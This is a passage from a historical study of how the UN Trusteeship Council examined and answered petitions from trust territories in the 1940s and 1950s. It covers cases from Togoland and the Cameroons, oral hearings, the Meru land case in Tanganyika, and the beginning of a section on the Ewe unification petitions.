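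The criticism that sorting petitions caused complaints to be overlooked is most convincing for petitions that contained both a general demand and a specific grievance. The committee already knew how to merge complaints about one incident and obtain a single set of observations on them. Bendryshev's proposal would have extended that method to the 333 petitions with a modest amount of extra work, so its rejection is hard to justify by workload alone.

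The Council was also supposed to consider general petitions when it examined the territory's annual report. Most general petitions came from the Cameroons. In early 1959 the Council discussed the future of the two Cameroons territories, the subject of many of these petitions, but decided not to examine their annual reports in detail. Complaints in general petitions about other matters, such as schools or arrests, therefore lost their main remaining chance of being heard.

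As territories became independent, fewer petitions arrived. In June 1961 the Standing Committee agreed that there was no need to classify or circulate 291 communications about Somaliland, which had reached the UN as the trusteeship there was ending. The United Nations study of the following years reports that the Council abolished the Committee on Classification at the same session because the number of petitions had fallen.

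## How a written petition was examined and answered

In the Council's first years, its members judged the substance of petitions in full session. From 1950, a small committee did most of this work.

### From screening to recommending

The ad hoc committees the Council appointed under rule 90 of the 1947 rules could make only a preliminary examination. Representatives of eleven states took up one such committee's report on 25 November 1947, according to a United Nations record. The Council's minutes show that at its fourth session, in 1949, it chose Belgium, Mexico, the Soviet Union and the United States "to screen petitions".

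In June 1950 the Council expanded the committee's role. Its six member states were to study each petition and any observations on it, then recommend what the Council should do. The committee examined ten petitions in four meetings between 14 and 28 June, and its reports appear in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records, Seventh Session, Annex, Volume II* (1950).

France gave its observations on several petitions from French Cameroons only orally, at the committee's second meeting, so some of these cases depended on what its representative knew. A political group at Otélé had complained that a local official sentenced people without trial. The French representative replied that the group had given no names or dates, so France could not comment. N. Skouloukos, a transport contractor, claimed two million francs. The representative said the courts had already decided the matter, but he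 was not sure whether their judgment covered an indemnity the governor had offered. The committee postponed the case until it could read the judgment.

The government's evidence sometimes weakened its own case. Njaillou Ousmanon, a postal clerk, had been sentenced in his absence to eighteen months in prison after six letters went missing. The representative conceded that the sentence might have been excessive and said that Ousmanon had been released after about six months, but that postal service regulations still prevented him from getting his job back.

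The General Assembly raised the idea of a permanent committee in resolution 435 (V) of 1950. The Council created the Standing Committee on Petitions in 1952 by its resolution 425 (X). According to the United Nations study of practice in the 1960s, the committee also examined any oral petition that the Council referred to it.

| Date | Administering members | Non-administering members | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
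| 1949 | Belgium, United States | Mexico, Soviet Union | Screen petitions |
| June 1950 | Belgium, New Zealand, United States | China, Dominican Republic, Philippines | Recommend action on each petition |
| July 1952 | Australia, New Zealand, United States | China, El Salvador, Soviet Union | Draft resolutions, as the Standing Committee |
| Early 1954 | Australia, Belgium, United Kingdom | El Salvador, Syria, Soviet Union | Same |
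| June 1956 | Belgium, France, United Kingdom | Burma, China, Soviet Union | Same |
| 1960 | Belgium, United Kingdom, United States | China, India, Soviet Union | Same |

A state could sit on the committee that examined complaints from a territory it administered. The United Kingdom did so for British Togoland in 1954. In June 1956 a French delegate chaired the committee while it examined complaints against the French authorities in Togoland.

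### One petition from complaint to reply

J. J. Amoa, a teacher in British Togoland, wrote to the UN in September 1953. He said he had lost his post as headmaster of a Presbyterian school at Kpandu because of his political views. He opposed integrating the territory into the Gold Coast, the neighbouring British colony. His new post was junior and more than a hundred miles away, and he had to pay for the move himself. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petitions Concerning Togoland under British Administration* (1954) sets out how the Standing Committee handled his case.

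Amoa's petition arose from a talk that S. G. Antor, the leader of a political party, gave at the middle school in Kpandu in January 1953. Amoa attached four letters. In one, the Assistant Education Officer accused Amoa of letting Antor visit without the school manager's permission, knowing that the visit was political. In another, the officer told the regional secretary of the Convention People's Party, which governed the Gold Coast, that disciplinary measures against Amoa were under way. In his own letter, Amoa wrote that the manager had been away and that Antor had avoided politics. The school's staff secretary wrote that Antor had spoken about the United Nations, a topic in the syllabus.

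In its observations, the United Kingdom replied that Amoa had broken a 1949 circular against party politics in schools, and it enclosed the instructions. It considered that he had acted improperly by inviting a party leader whose opinions many parents did not share.

The committee took up the petition on 12 February 1954 and questioned the British special representative, M. Ensor. He said that the complaint against Amoa had come from an officer of the Convention People's Party. The education officer and the school manager had then decided that Antor's talk was political and agreed on the penalty. The Church, which employed Amoa, ordered his transfer, and the Education Department approved it. Ensor denied that anyone had punished Amoa for his opinions and said that Amoa had recently become a headmaster again.

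On 3 March the committee adopted a draft resolution by three votes to two, with one abstention. It also recommended, under rule 90, that the Council require no special information from the British government about its response to the resolution.

The Council adopted the text as resolution 989 (XIII) at the same session. According to its later summary, the Council noted the British explanation that Amoa had broken instructions on admitting visitors to schools, and that he had since regained his rank.

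Rule 93 required the Secretary-General to inform both the petitioner and the administering authority of the Council's answer. Three resolutions on British Togoland cases, reproduced in UN Trusteeship Council (1952), repeated this instruction. Each cited Article 87(b), listed what the special representative had said, gave the Council's answer, and ended by inviting the Secretary-General to send it. A petitioner could learn the government's position from such a text, but not how members had voted or why they preferred one account to another.

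The committee never established what Antor had told the pupils. It had the staff secretary's letter on one side and Ensor's account of the manager's opinion on the other. The manager could have said whether he had agreed with the education officer that the lecture was political, which Amoa denied in his later letter.

Some petitions left the committee without a draft. Gilbert Osei, another teacher at Kpandu, had lost his job after refusing to attend Saturday training classes, and he wanted his pay for the rest of the term. Ensor said that the school had withheld a month's wages it owed Osei because he had not accounted for a similar sum in school fees. One proposal was to tell Osei about the government's explanation and his right to go to court. A rival proposal was to ask the government to help him recover the money. The votes on both proposals tied twice, so the committee had nothing to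 propose to the Council.

### The government as the main witness

The committee had no investigators, and the special representative was usually the only person present who could speak about the facts in detail. Members could press him, but they had few ways to check his answers.

The UN Trusteeship Council's *Summary Record of the Hundred and Forty-Ninth Meeting* (1954) records an example of such questioning. On 15 March 1954 the committee discussed Vincente Vovor, whom the administration had dismissed as chief of a customs post in French Togoland. France's special representative, Apedo-Amah, said that a disciplinary council had found Vovor at least negligent in his dealings with a known smuggler. Sumskoi, the Soviet representative, asked whether Vovor's replacement belonged to the Parti togolais du progrès, the party close to the administration. Apedo-Amah did not answer the question, but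 replied that the administration took no account of its employees' politics.

Apedo-Amah also could not produce Vovor's personnel file. It was confidential and he did not have it with him, although the disciplinary council had used it. Vovor had appealed to an administrative tribunal in April 1953, but the tribunal had not yet met on the case, and Apedo-Amah could not say when it would.

Sumskoi thought the petition itself clearly showed political persecution and proposed that the Council call for an end to it. Petherbridge of Australia objected that Vovor had given no evidence of a political motive. Petherbridge wanted the Council to note the disciplinary ruling and ask France to report the result of the appeal. His proposal seems better because it at least sought the outcome of a second inquiry, while Sumskoi treated an allegation as proof.

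On the same day the committee considered the case of Mathias Natey, a dismissed garage worker whose brother was prominent in JUVENTO, a nationalist youth movement. Apedo-Amah attributed the dismissal to budget cuts and poor work, and said that other members of Natey's family still worked for the administration. Their employment was evidence against a political motive, though Apedo-Amah's side had an interest in presenting it.

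Members occasionally had knowledge of their own. Pauly Agbetete, who had fled to British Togoland, said that the French authorities had made arbitrary arrests when a visiting mission passed through. Scheyven of Belgium, who had served on that mission, told the committee that the mission had made many enquiries and found such allegations untrue. The committee's chairman, Quirós of El Salvador, had served on it too. He agreed with Scheyven only in part and referred members to his opinion on political freedom in the mission's report. The committee could therefore compare the French account with those of two members who had made the journey.

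By 1954 the Standing Committee sometimes asked petitioners to clarify obscure points. A draft resolution in the UN Trusteeship Council papers for that year would have gone further, allowing the committee, in serious cases with grave difficulties over the facts, to show petitioners the government's observations before it examined their petitions. The draft's sponsors acknowledged that no rule provided for this but thought it compatible with the spirit of the Charter. The change would have allowed someone like Amoa to challenge the manager's supposed agreement before the Council relied on it.

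### The stock reply

The Council usually answered petitioners by stating that it "draws the attention of the petitioner to the observations of the Administering Authority". Many resolutions also referred to the special representative's statement and listed its main points. All three resolutions in the 1952 report on British Togoland used this formula, as did the first six draft resolutions in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Petitions Concerning the Trust Territory of Togoland under French Administration* (1956), a Standing Committee report of 26 June.

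The formula had some justification, because the Council could not hear witnesses in the territories, and referring to the government's account let it avoid findings it could not support. Sometimes that account also gave a petitioner the information he needed. Seth Golovi, who was sixteen, had written that he could not afford to finish school and become an architect. The British government stated in its observations that his mother's family would pay his fees if he lived with them, and that he could compete for a government bursary. Ensor offered to have a welfare officer visit him.

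The formula was much less suitable when a petitioner disputed a government's account of what had happened, because the Council would then send the petitioner that same account in a resolution under its own name.

#### A police visit to Kuma-Apoti

Gustave Amedome and François Dakou complained about a police visit to Kuma-Apoti, a village in French Togoland. They alleged that the police had fired shots, and cited spent cartridges and grenade splinters as evidence. France replied to Dakou in writing that the facts were not as he had described them. It otherwise referred to its reply to Amedome, which had confirmed the local authority's observations. The account that reached New York therefore came from officials in the territory where the police had acted.

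René Doise, the special representative, told the committee that the police had gone to inquire into an unauthorized demonstration on a public road. He said that nobody had been arrested and that the village chief had not had to contribute 500 francs and a sheep towards the cost of the inquiry. He denied that the police had fired, and suggested that the petitioners could easily have found the cartridges or splinters at a nearby rifle range.

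France's explanation was possible, although a rifle range would account for cartridges better than for grenade splinters. The committee's report mentions no examination of the fragments and no witness from the village. Its draft resolution drew the petitioners' attention to the French statements, in particular that the charge about the shots was "without foundation". These words only repeated what France had said, but Amedome and Dakou could easily have read them as a finding by the Council.

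The same report contains one complaint that the committee could check. Maboudou, a local JUVENTO leader at Palimé, said he had been turned away when he tried to see the 1955 visiting mission. France replied that he had attended an interview with the mission on 8 September. The mission had recorded meeting the local branch of JUVENTO in Palimé that day, and the draft resolution cited both the mission and France.

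France's observations on events at Sokodé, a town further north, were less convincing. France said it had been unable to verify incidents that one petitioner said had taken place at night, but also that the atrocities he described existed "only in the petitioner's imagination". Without verifying the incidents, it had little basis for such a confident denial. The committee could question Doise about this, but he defended the administration's position by citing its own inquiry.

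#### The expulsion of Mensan Aihtson

The Council sometimes asked a government to act. France had expelled Mensan Aihtson from French Togoland on the ground that he was not a native of the territory. The President of JUVENTO petitioned on his behalf, and in 1954 the Council adopted resolution 1063 (XIV), requesting that France reconsider the decision and let Aihtson return if he asked to. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petitions Concerning the Trust Territory of Togoland under French Administration* (1956), a working paper officials prepared that February, describes what followed.

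The special representative had said that the administration would consider the case if Aihtson could prove he was a Togolander. In February 1955 the French authorities let him return for a few days to look for proof, later extended his permit to more than five weeks, and then expelled him again. JUVENTO sent another petition, and this time the Council used the stock reply. In resolution 1365 (XVI), it drew the petitioner's attention to France's observations that Aihtson had not produced "the least proof" of Togolese origin. It also cited the French representative's statement that Aihtson had previously given his birthplace as Dahomey and then as the Cameroons, and that he had two criminal convictions.

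Aihtson's version differed on the central point. He wrote on 4 April 1955 that he had obtained an affidavit of his origin on 18 March, with the fingerprints of eight people, and had submitted it to the authorities for validation. When they delayed, he asked on 28 March for permission to settle in the territory again. The next day he received a summons, which led to his expulsion. He enclosed a copy of the affidavit and added that an appeal court had quashed the sentence on which the deportation order relied.

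France answered this letter by referring the UN to its earlier statements. The local authority repeated that Aihtson had never supplied any proof. Neither reply addressed the affidavit. The affidavit might have been false or insufficient, especially if Aihtson had claimed two other birthplaces, but France could have explained why it rejected the document. The Council had not yet examined Aihtson's letter when it adopted its second resolution. He presented his case again in person to the visiting mission in September 1955, and his two petitions were still pending before the Standing Committee in February 1956.

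The Council's request that France reconsider the case probably helped him obtain the temporary permit, since the French authorities granted it after the first resolution. That makes the second resolution more disappointing, because in it the Council accepted France's account of how it had reconsidered.

#### Petro Ndarboi's land at Arusha

Petro Ndarboi petitioned for compensation after the British administration in Tanganyika extended the township of Arusha by taking land he claimed. The Council answered in 1952 with resolution 438 (X), which it later summarized in a list of communications. The resolution drew his attention to the British observations that he was only a tenant, that his tenancy covered a small part of the land, and that he could therefore claim compensation only from his landlords. A district commissioner had already reviewed and adjusted the amount. If Ndarboi wanted more,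 he could take his claim to the appropriate court.

This reply was more useful than a bare denial because it explained the government's legal position and told him where he could contest it. But it also accepted the government's description of his rights in the land, on which the whole claim depended.

Ndarboi wrote again, to the visiting mission that toured East Africa in 1954, and asked for a satisfactory settlement. Officials classed his letter as a communication about a petition the Council had already examined, so in practice the stock reply had closed the case without settling it.

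#### A misleading assurance

The formula could also harm petitioners. Alfa Yaya and El Hadji Issa had fled French Togoland and petitioned the UN from abroad. France replied that the authorities had issued an arrest warrant for Yaya over an assault on two policemen, but that Issa was not wanted. In resolution 1070 (XIV) the Council noted this reply but still told both men that they were "completely free to return to the Territory".

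Yaya went back in March 1955. A court tried him on 8 March and sentenced him to eighteen months in prison and a fine, the same penalty it had imposed in his absence. JUVENTO told the UN that the refugees had returned because they trusted its recommendations. France answered that it had sent word through a local notable that everyone except Yaya could return safely. Whether or not Yaya received that message, the Council made a mistake in its resolution by giving both men the same assurance, even though the French observations had distinguished between them.

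The Council gave a similar reply to Fritz Bassah, another refugee, in resolution 1222 (XV). When he returned to his village in May 1955, a teacher from the pro-government party read a copy of the resolution aloud. Bassah said officials expelled him anyway, and that one told him the UN could do nothing against France. The French authorities called this account a figment of his imagination and said friends had frightened him into leaving. Either way, people in the village had taken the Council's words as a practical guarantee.

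### The Soviet criticism and the end of the committee

The Soviet Union had objected to the committee's replies from the beginning. In July 1952 its representative voted against the whole report on three petitions from British Togoland, arguing that the draft resolutions ignored the inhabitants' interests and did not recommend urgent measures to satisfy the petitioners. In response to two of the petitions, he wanted the Council to recommend separate legislative and administrative bodies for the territory, but the committee rejected this by four votes to one, with one abstention.

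In one of those three resolutions, the Council used the formula even though the government had decided to act. The head chief of the Nawuri people had petitioned about a local election for which many of his people had registered too late. The United Kingdom decided to hold new elections in the two wards concerned. The Council drew the chief's attention to the British observations, as usual, and noted the decision with satisfaction.

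By the summer of 1961 petitions had become fewer, and India proposed that the Council discontinue the Standing Committee. Tanganyika was about to become independent, and the General Assembly would soon discuss the future of Ruanda-Urundi. The Soviet representative supported the proposal on broader grounds. According to the United Nations study, he said that the examination of petitions had become "a mere formality", because the committee often only drew the petitioner's attention to the administering authority's observations. He added that the committee was not really a standing one, since it did not meet between sessions. A year earlier the Soviet Union had urged it to meet between sessions as often as necessary.

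Australia replied that there would probably be too many petitions for the Council to examine them all itself. It thought the committee could still do useful preliminary work. This was a reasonable answer to India's point about numbers, but it did not address the Soviet complaint about the replies.

The charge that the procedure was a formality was partly fair. In 1960, at its twenty-sixth session, the Council disposed of 448 petitions with 80 resolutions, an average of more than five petitions per resolution. But members asked detailed questions at the committee's earlier meetings, and many of these came from Soviet delegates. The weakness was that the reply then consisted mainly of the accused government's answers.

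When French Cameroons and French Togoland became independent in 1960, the Council decided that no further action was necessary on the remaining petitions from these territories. These included 95 specific petitions from the Cameroons and 24 from Togoland.

The Council accepted a proposal from the United Arab Republic to postpone its decision on the Standing Committee and elect no new members for the time being, with eight members in favour and five abstaining. At its next session it suspended rule 90. In 1962 the Council deleted the rule by adopting a United Kingdom draft resolution without objection as resolution 2134 (XXIX).

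Only three trust territories then remained, and ten petitions had arrived from them. The Council adopted a resolution on one, took other decisions on six and took no action on three. Over the next four sessions it examined another twenty petitions and adopted no resolutions on them.

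## Oral hearings before the Council and the General Assembly

Petitioners who only wrote to the Council had little chance to answer the government's account before the Council relied on it. A hearing gave them that chance, because they could answer questions about what both sides had said. Few people obtained a hearing. Between 1947 and 1959 the Council granted 35 of the 55 requests it received, while it examined 3,956 written petitions individually.

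### How a hearing worked

Speakers normally had to submit a written petition first, and rule 80 limited them to the subject of that petition. Under rule 87 in the June 1956 United Nations edition of the rules, a petitioner could send a request for a hearing to the Secretary-General or give it to the administering authority, which had to forward it promptly. Rule 88 required the Secretary-General to notify the Council's members promptly of every request from an ordinary trust territory.

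The Council normally voted on each request for a hearing. Between sessions its President could grant one on his own, but he first had to ask the administering authority whether it saw substantial reasons for the Council to discuss the matter. If it did, he had to leave the decision to the Council, so the authority could delay a hearing but could not refuse one by itself.

Representatives of the member states, including states that governed trust territories, questioned the petitioners. Hearings could be public or private, and rule 91 allowed the Council to appoint one or more of its members to hear a petitioner on its behalf.

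Petitioners took no part in the Council's discussions after their hearings. In 1953 the Council refused to let one of them join the rest of its discussion of the territory, even without a vote. According to the United Nations study of the years to 1954, most petitioners heard after the creation of the Standing Committee spoke about general conditions. The Council adopted no separate resolutions in reply to them, but took their views into account under the relevant agenda item. In 1956, however, it heard petitioners from French Cameroons and then adopted a resolution containing recommendations to France.

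People who could not travel could speak to a visiting mission. Under rule 89, the mission made a record of what they said, and the Secretary-General circulated it to the Council's members and asked the administering authority for comments. The local authority also received a copy, so officials could have a written version of a complaint even if the person making it had avoided putting it on paper.

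### The journey to New York

Rule 98 made the United Nations pay all the expenses of visiting missions, including travel. The rules on petitions had no such provision, and petitioners had to find the money for the journey themselves. Yemen's representative told the Fourth Committee in 1953 that some territories sent people to New York despite very meagre resources, which he took to mean that they thought the trip necessary.

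A petitioner also needed an American visa. Acheson (1952) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Department of State* that two people whose organizations the Fourth Committee had agreed to hear were having trouble getting one. Ruben Um Nyobe of the Union des Populations du Cameroun, a nationalist party in French Cameroons, had run into difficulties in Paris. Abdullahi Issa of the Somali Youth League had applied in Cairo on 20 October and still had no visa in mid-November. The UN's legal department held that the committee's approval amounted to a UN invitation and that the United States was therefore obliged to admit them under its host-country agreement with the UN.

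Um Nyobe reached New York, but only two of the five organizations from French Cameroons that the committee agreed to hear that autumn sent a speaker. By 1954 three organizations had also obtained a hearing before the Council and sent nobody, and in 1958 another applicant to the Council failed to appear.

### Requests granted and refused

The Council's decisions varied a good deal from one period to the next.

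| Period | Requests | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1954 | 26 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 1955 and 1956 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| 1957 to 1959 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 73% |

According to the United Nations study covering 1955 and 1956, all six hearings granted in those years concerned general questions already before the Council, and all the speakers lived in the territories. A person with a private grievance was therefore much less likely to be heard than a political organization.

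| Year | Territory | Requests refused | Ground or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 to 1952 | Various | 3 | The petitioners lived outside the territories concerned |
| 1953 | Ruanda-Urundi | 4 | The Council thought a hearing would not serve the petitioners' interests |
| 1954 | French Cameroons | 1 | The Fourth Committee had just heard the petitioner |
| 1955 | French Cameroons | 3 | The Council suggested that the petitioners approach the next visiting mission |
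| 1955 | British Togoland | 1 | The organization wanted an attorney living outside the territory to speak for it |
| 1955 | French Cameroons | 1 | The petitioner asked the Council to reconsider an earlier refusal |
| 1956 | French Cameroons | 3 | France had dissolved the organizations |
| 1958 | French Cameroons | 3 | The Fourth Committee had already heard the petitioners |
| 1959 | French Cameroons | 1 | The subject was not on the Council's agenda |

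French Cameroons accounted for at least twelve of the twenty refusals. Many of the votes were close. The Council refused the 1954 request by six votes to five, with one abstention, and the three requests from dissolved organizations by seven to five, with two abstentions. The petitioner who asked for reconsideration lost on a six-to-six vote.

In the case of the attorney, seven members voted against the request. They pointed out that the Fourth Committee had refused a similar one and feared setting a precedent that would be hard to control. Rule 80 did not prohibit a petitioner from speaking through a lawyer. Governments brought officials and advisers to the hearings, so the refusal widened an existing imbalance between them and the petitioners.

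The Council suggested early in 1955 that the petitioners see a visiting mission, which meant a wait of several months because the mission to the Cameroons did not begin its work until October.

The Council's 1958 refusals to hear three petitioners are the hardest to justify. Opponents of the hearings argued that the Fourth Committee had already heard the petitioners at length and would give them another opportunity, and that the matter under discussion was for the Council's members alone. One request failed by seven votes to five, with two abstentions, and the others by seven to six, with one abstention. Yet at the same session, without having heard the petitioners, the Council asked its visiting mission to recommend how the people of French Cameroons should express their wishes about their future.

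### Petitioners from outside the territories

The 1947 rules admitted petitions from "other parties" anywhere in the world, but members disagreed over whether these petitioners should also speak. The main debate was in the summer of 1958, over two requests concerning the Pacific Islands. The United Nations study of practice from 1957 to 1959 summarizes the members' positions.

The United Kingdom argued that the trusteeship system already provided well for petitioners from the territories, that their views should be the Council's main concern, and that it might be unnecessary to hear people from elsewhere. It still wanted the Council to consider each case on its merits. France proposed a test of whether the petitioner was qualified to speak and had something to tell the Council.

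Australia had the longest list of considerations, including the substance of the petition, the petitioner's nationality and connection with the territory, the attitude of the administering authority and the Council's other business. It also asked whether it was expedient to hear "a stream of petitioners" who lived close to UN headquarters. This was a reasonable worry about access, because people in New York could reach the Council far more easily than people in Tanganyika. But Australia's approach would have reduced the number of outsiders heard without helping inhabitants of the trust territories to travel.

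The Soviet Union and India argued that neither rule 77, on who could petition, nor rule 80 distinguished between inhabitants and others. They also thought the Council could hardly object to granting hearings to non-residents when the General Assembly had already done so. They were right about the wording, but rule 80 said only that the Council "may" hear people, which left members free to take residence into account.

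The United States, which governed the islands, did not oppose the hearings but asked that the speakers keep to the welfare of the inhabitants and avoid matters that other UN bodies were considering. The Council granted the hearings without opposition.

The United Kingdom raised the question of principle again at the next session, in early 1959, when someone asked to speak in support of a written petition about Tanganyika. The Council granted the hearing by seven votes to none, with seven abstentions, and then referred the question to the Standing Committee.

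### The Fourth Committee as a second forum

The General Assembly heard petitioners in its Fourth Committee, where administering authorities had far less influence than in the Council. In July 1952 they held six of the Council's twelve seats, but only six of about sixty votes in the Fourth Committee, where many members were former colonies or critical of colonial rule.

That autumn the committee granted eleven hearings, on a land dispute in Tanganyika, the unification of the Ewe people and of Togoland, and political questions in the Cameroons and Somaliland. Sylvanus Olympio was the best-known speaker on unification. The next year, a representative of Pakistan observed that the committee had accepted nearly every request.

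Administering authorities objected more to the committee's readiness to grant hearings than to the hearings themselves. According to the United Nations record of the 1952 debate, Pignon of France said that his government favoured oral hearings in principle. But he saw the committee as an "organ of appeal", which should take up petitions only after the Trusteeship Council had examined them. He found the request from the Union des Populations du Cameroun both general and vague.

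The order Pignon proposed suited a complaint about a particular incident, since the Council had a procedure for collecting the government's reply. It was less suitable for political demands, on which the Council was often evenly divided. Opponents of hearings in the Council also argued the opposite in 1954 and 1958, saying that a hearing before the Fourth Committee made one in the Council unnecessary.

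#### The British proposal of 1953

In September 1953 the United Kingdom proposed a sub-committee of eight members to advise the Fourth Committee on how to handle requests for hearings and what to consider in individual cases. Four of the eight would have come from the Trusteeship Council. The United Nations' *Fourth Committee, 320th Meeting* records the debate of 29 September.

Pignon defended the plan by citing Article 87, under which the Assembly "may" accept petitions. He said that "may" did not mean "must" in any language, and that the committee accepted requests automatically to avoid the responsibility of judging them. Israel supported the proposal on the grounds that the committee could achieve little without the cooperation of the states that governed the territories, and so should look for ways to narrow its disagreement with them.

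Most of the opponents suspected that the plan would restrict hearings, whatever its sponsor intended. Menon of India was at first inclined to support it, but changed her mind after some delegations suggested that the Charter gave no right to an oral hearing. Uruguay objected to handing the Assembly's work to members of another body, and Venezuela said that an administering authority should advise on petitions about its territory, not act as both judge and litigant. Indonesia's representative said that the Fourth Committee received requests for hearings because the Trusteeship Council had failed to do its duty.

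The argument about saving time was weak. Poland said that there had never been very many requests, and that it mattered little if they required one or two extra meetings in a session. Mexico said the committee had already spent far longer discussing the sub-committee than examining the seven requests before it.

Hopkinson, the British representative, dropped the reserved seats for Council members from the plan and stressed that the advice would not be binding. The committee still rejected it by 23 votes to 22, with 12 abstentions.

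The dispute resumed at the Assembly's 1955 session. According to the United Nations record, Rivas of Venezuela objected that the preamble of a new draft resolution amounted to a censure of the committee and of delegations, such as his own, that had always voted in favour of the inhabitants. Bell of the United States said that the committee often did not know what a petitioner wanted to discuss when considering a request, and that a better procedure would help petitioners themselves. This defect was real, since a committee that knew the subject in advance could prepare better questions. But the British proposal had tied preparation to criteria for admission, and by then many delegations distrusted any reform that governing states supported.

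### The Meru land case

The Meru, a people of about 38,000 living on and around Mount Meru in northern Tanganyika, took a grievance to both the Council and the General Assembly in 1952. In late 1951 the British administration had evicted some of them from Ngare-Nanyuki, an area north of the mountain, to make room for European cattle ranches.

Britain explained in observations that the United Nations circulated in January 1952 that a land commission had recommended the change. The commission, led by a judge named Wilson, proposed in its 1947 report to set aside the mainly arid land north and north-east of the mountain for ranching and move the small Meru population living there to better land further south, next to the main tribal area. The government of Tanganyika announced the scheme in June 1949.

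#### The hearing before the Council

The Council heard the Meru representatives over several meetings in the summer of 1952. The United Nations' *Conseil de tutelle, onzième session, 451e séance* (1952) shows that the hearing continued on 21 July, with Khalidy of Iraq, who had defended the direct route to the Secretary-General five years earlier, presiding. The Council then sent the case to the Standing Committee, which also heard the petitioners.

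The Council responded with resolution 468 (XI). Its recommendations, as quoted in the British parliament on 30 July (Hansard, 1952), favoured the resettlement. The Council recommended that Britain "intensify its educational campaign" to convince the Meru that moving would relieve congestion in the tribal area, and draw up a community development plan to direct their activities into "constructive channels". It hoped that Britain would open up more land and asked for further information, but it did not recommend the return of Ngare-Nanyuki. At the same session, it also rejected a petition from a European farmer.

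News of what the petitioners were saying at the hearing in New York caused disquiet in Tanganyika, and the government responded with a White Paper, *The Meru Land Problem*, which it presented to the territory's Legislative Council. This gave the petitioners a detailed public account of the eviction that they could dispute before the Fourth Committee.

#### The questions in the Fourth Committee

The Fourth Committee approved the Meru Citizens Union's request on 22 October. The United Nations' *Fourth Committee, 287th Meeting* (1952) records the second part of the hearing, on 1 December. Kirilo Japhet and a colleague named Seaton sat at the committee table, and Japhet answered questions from New Zealand, the Soviet Union, Poland, Yemen, Yugoslavia and Pakistan.

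Scott of New Zealand, itself an administering authority, questioned Japhet most closely about the facts. He asked how rainfall and soil could differ so much between Ngare-Nanyuki and Kingori, the resettlement area, when they were only nine to twenty miles apart. Japhet replied that the land sloped steeply and that Ngare-Nanyuki lay higher, near forests that attracted rain. He said it had a river and no tsetse fly, while Kingori depended on scarce rain and had many flies and mosquitoes. Scott also asked how the tribe had learned of the Council's resolution. Japhet said that someone had translated it into Swahili and that a general tribal council had discussed it.

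Much of Japhet's evidence concerned the use of force. He said a government official told a large meeting on 6 July 1951 that further discussion was useless. After a UN visiting mission left Tanganyika that September, officials ordered the Meru to provide labour to prepare Kingori. They refused, and police arrested many of their leaders. About 5,000 people protested at the district commissioner's office in Arusha and agreed to supply young men for the work if he released the leaders. During the evictions, Japhet said, the government seized and sold food and livestock and destroyed buildings, including a church that had cost 18,000 shillings.

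Delegates questioned Japhet about the government's claims in the White Paper. Yemen's representative asked whether the destroyed buildings had been poorly built and unfit to live in, as the White Paper stated. Poland's representative asked whether a very small group had engineered the resistance. Japhet denied both claims.

Japhet said that in October 1951 the administration had prepared a bill giving itself the power to remove the Meru, so the courts could not have intervened even if the Meru had appealed. The governor was the legal trustee of all African land. When the Soviet representative asked who would benefit from the eviction, Japhet replied that the government had announced the sale of about 78,000 acres to thirteen Europeans. None of them had started to cultivate the land, he said, though two had sent in cattle.

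#### The British reply

Mathieson, speaking for the United Kingdom, called Japhet's answers careful and largely accurate. He objected, fairly, that Indonesia and other delegations were drafting resolutions before they had heard the other side.

He argued mainly that the move affected few of Tanganyika's roughly eight million African inhabitants. The government estimated the number at 1,500, and the petitioners' own figure was 3,000. He said that the population of the Arusha and Meru tribes had risen from 33,000 in 1921 to 56,000 in 1946, so the territory had to use its land more productively. Large-scale ranching, he said, required money, skill and controlled conditions to keep herds pure and free of disease. He denied any racial motive and attributed the resistance to the "stubborn conservatism" of a limited group.

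Mathieson added that Europeans had lost more land under the scheme than Africans. Japhet's evidence weakens the comparison. He had said that most of the returned European farms were already unoccupied, because their German owners had left or lost them during the two world wars. Only one European, a Mrs Thomasius, had been living on her farm, and the High Court in Dar es Salaam had awarded her compensation.

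The committee had only the two sides' accounts of the quality of the land at Kingori. Mathieson cited a careful survey and the government's investment in piped water and a veterinary station, while Japhet maintained that the land was still worse. The survey might well have been sound, but it did not address the complaint that the government had forced people off land they wanted to keep.

He ended by warning that the committee could either help Britain carry out its obligations or leave Britain to choose between reversing its policy and continuing it despite a General Assembly resolution.

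#### The votes and the land

When the debate continued on 3 December, one delegate argued that the administration had taken the land solely for the thirteen settlers. According to the United Nations record, he relied on the petitioners' statement that only Europeans could take part in the meat and dairy programme. The committee then adopted a draft resolution inviting the United Kingdom to return the land to the displaced Meru. According to the Colonial Secretary's statement in Hansard (1952), 32 delegations voted for it and 17 against, with three abstentions.

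The draft still needed a two-thirds majority in the full General Assembly, as the Charter requires on questions about the operation of the trusteeship system. The committee had approved it by slightly less than that. The CIA's *Meru* records that the Assembly did not recommend returning the land.

Japhet appealed to the Trusteeship Council again the following July. He said the Meru would not accept compensation or any other scheme in place of the land, but did not want to adopt the methods of "some Africans in Kenya", where an armed revolt against British rule was under way. He asked the Council what he should tell his people. The Council again refused to recommend that Tanganyika return the land.

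Only the Fourth Committee supported the return of the land. A much later opinion article in The Citizen, *The legacy of Japheti Kirillo and the Meru land case, politics*, simplifies this to a UN resolution in favour of the Meru that Britain ignored. It adds that Japhet later toured Tanganyika to speak about the case, with the support of Julius Nyerere, the future leader of independent Tanganyika, and that the case became a rallying point for the nationalist movement.

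## The Ewe and Togoland unification petitions

The Ewe, a people living on the Gulf of Guinea in West Africa, wanted the UN to remove the borders between three territories governed by two states. They first petitioned in April 1947, and petitioners were still asking to speak about Togoland after the UN supervised a vote there in May 1956. In those nine years, the demand for unification went through nearly every part of the petition procedure.

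### How the borders divided the Ewe

Britain and Germany drew the first border through the Ewe-speaking area at the end of the nineteenth century, when they created the colonies of the Gold Coast and Togo. After the First World War, Britain and France split the German part between them (Skinner 2007). This left the Ewe divided among the Gold Coast, British Togoland and French Togoland.

Ewe leaders knew from experience that the border could be drawn differently. From 1914 to 1920, Britain administered most of Togoland, including the port of Lomé, and nearly all the Ewe lived under British rule. The permanent border of 1920 put Lomé and its hinterland under France. Petitioners complained that it separated villages from their chiefs and farmers from their land. During the Second World War, when the Vichy regime governed French Togoland, the border became almost impossible to cross.

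Britain ran the Gold Coast and British Togoland together, so the border between them had less effect on daily life. It was still very important at the UN, because the petition procedure did not cover the affairs of the Gold Coast, which was an ordinary colony.

### The petitions of 1947

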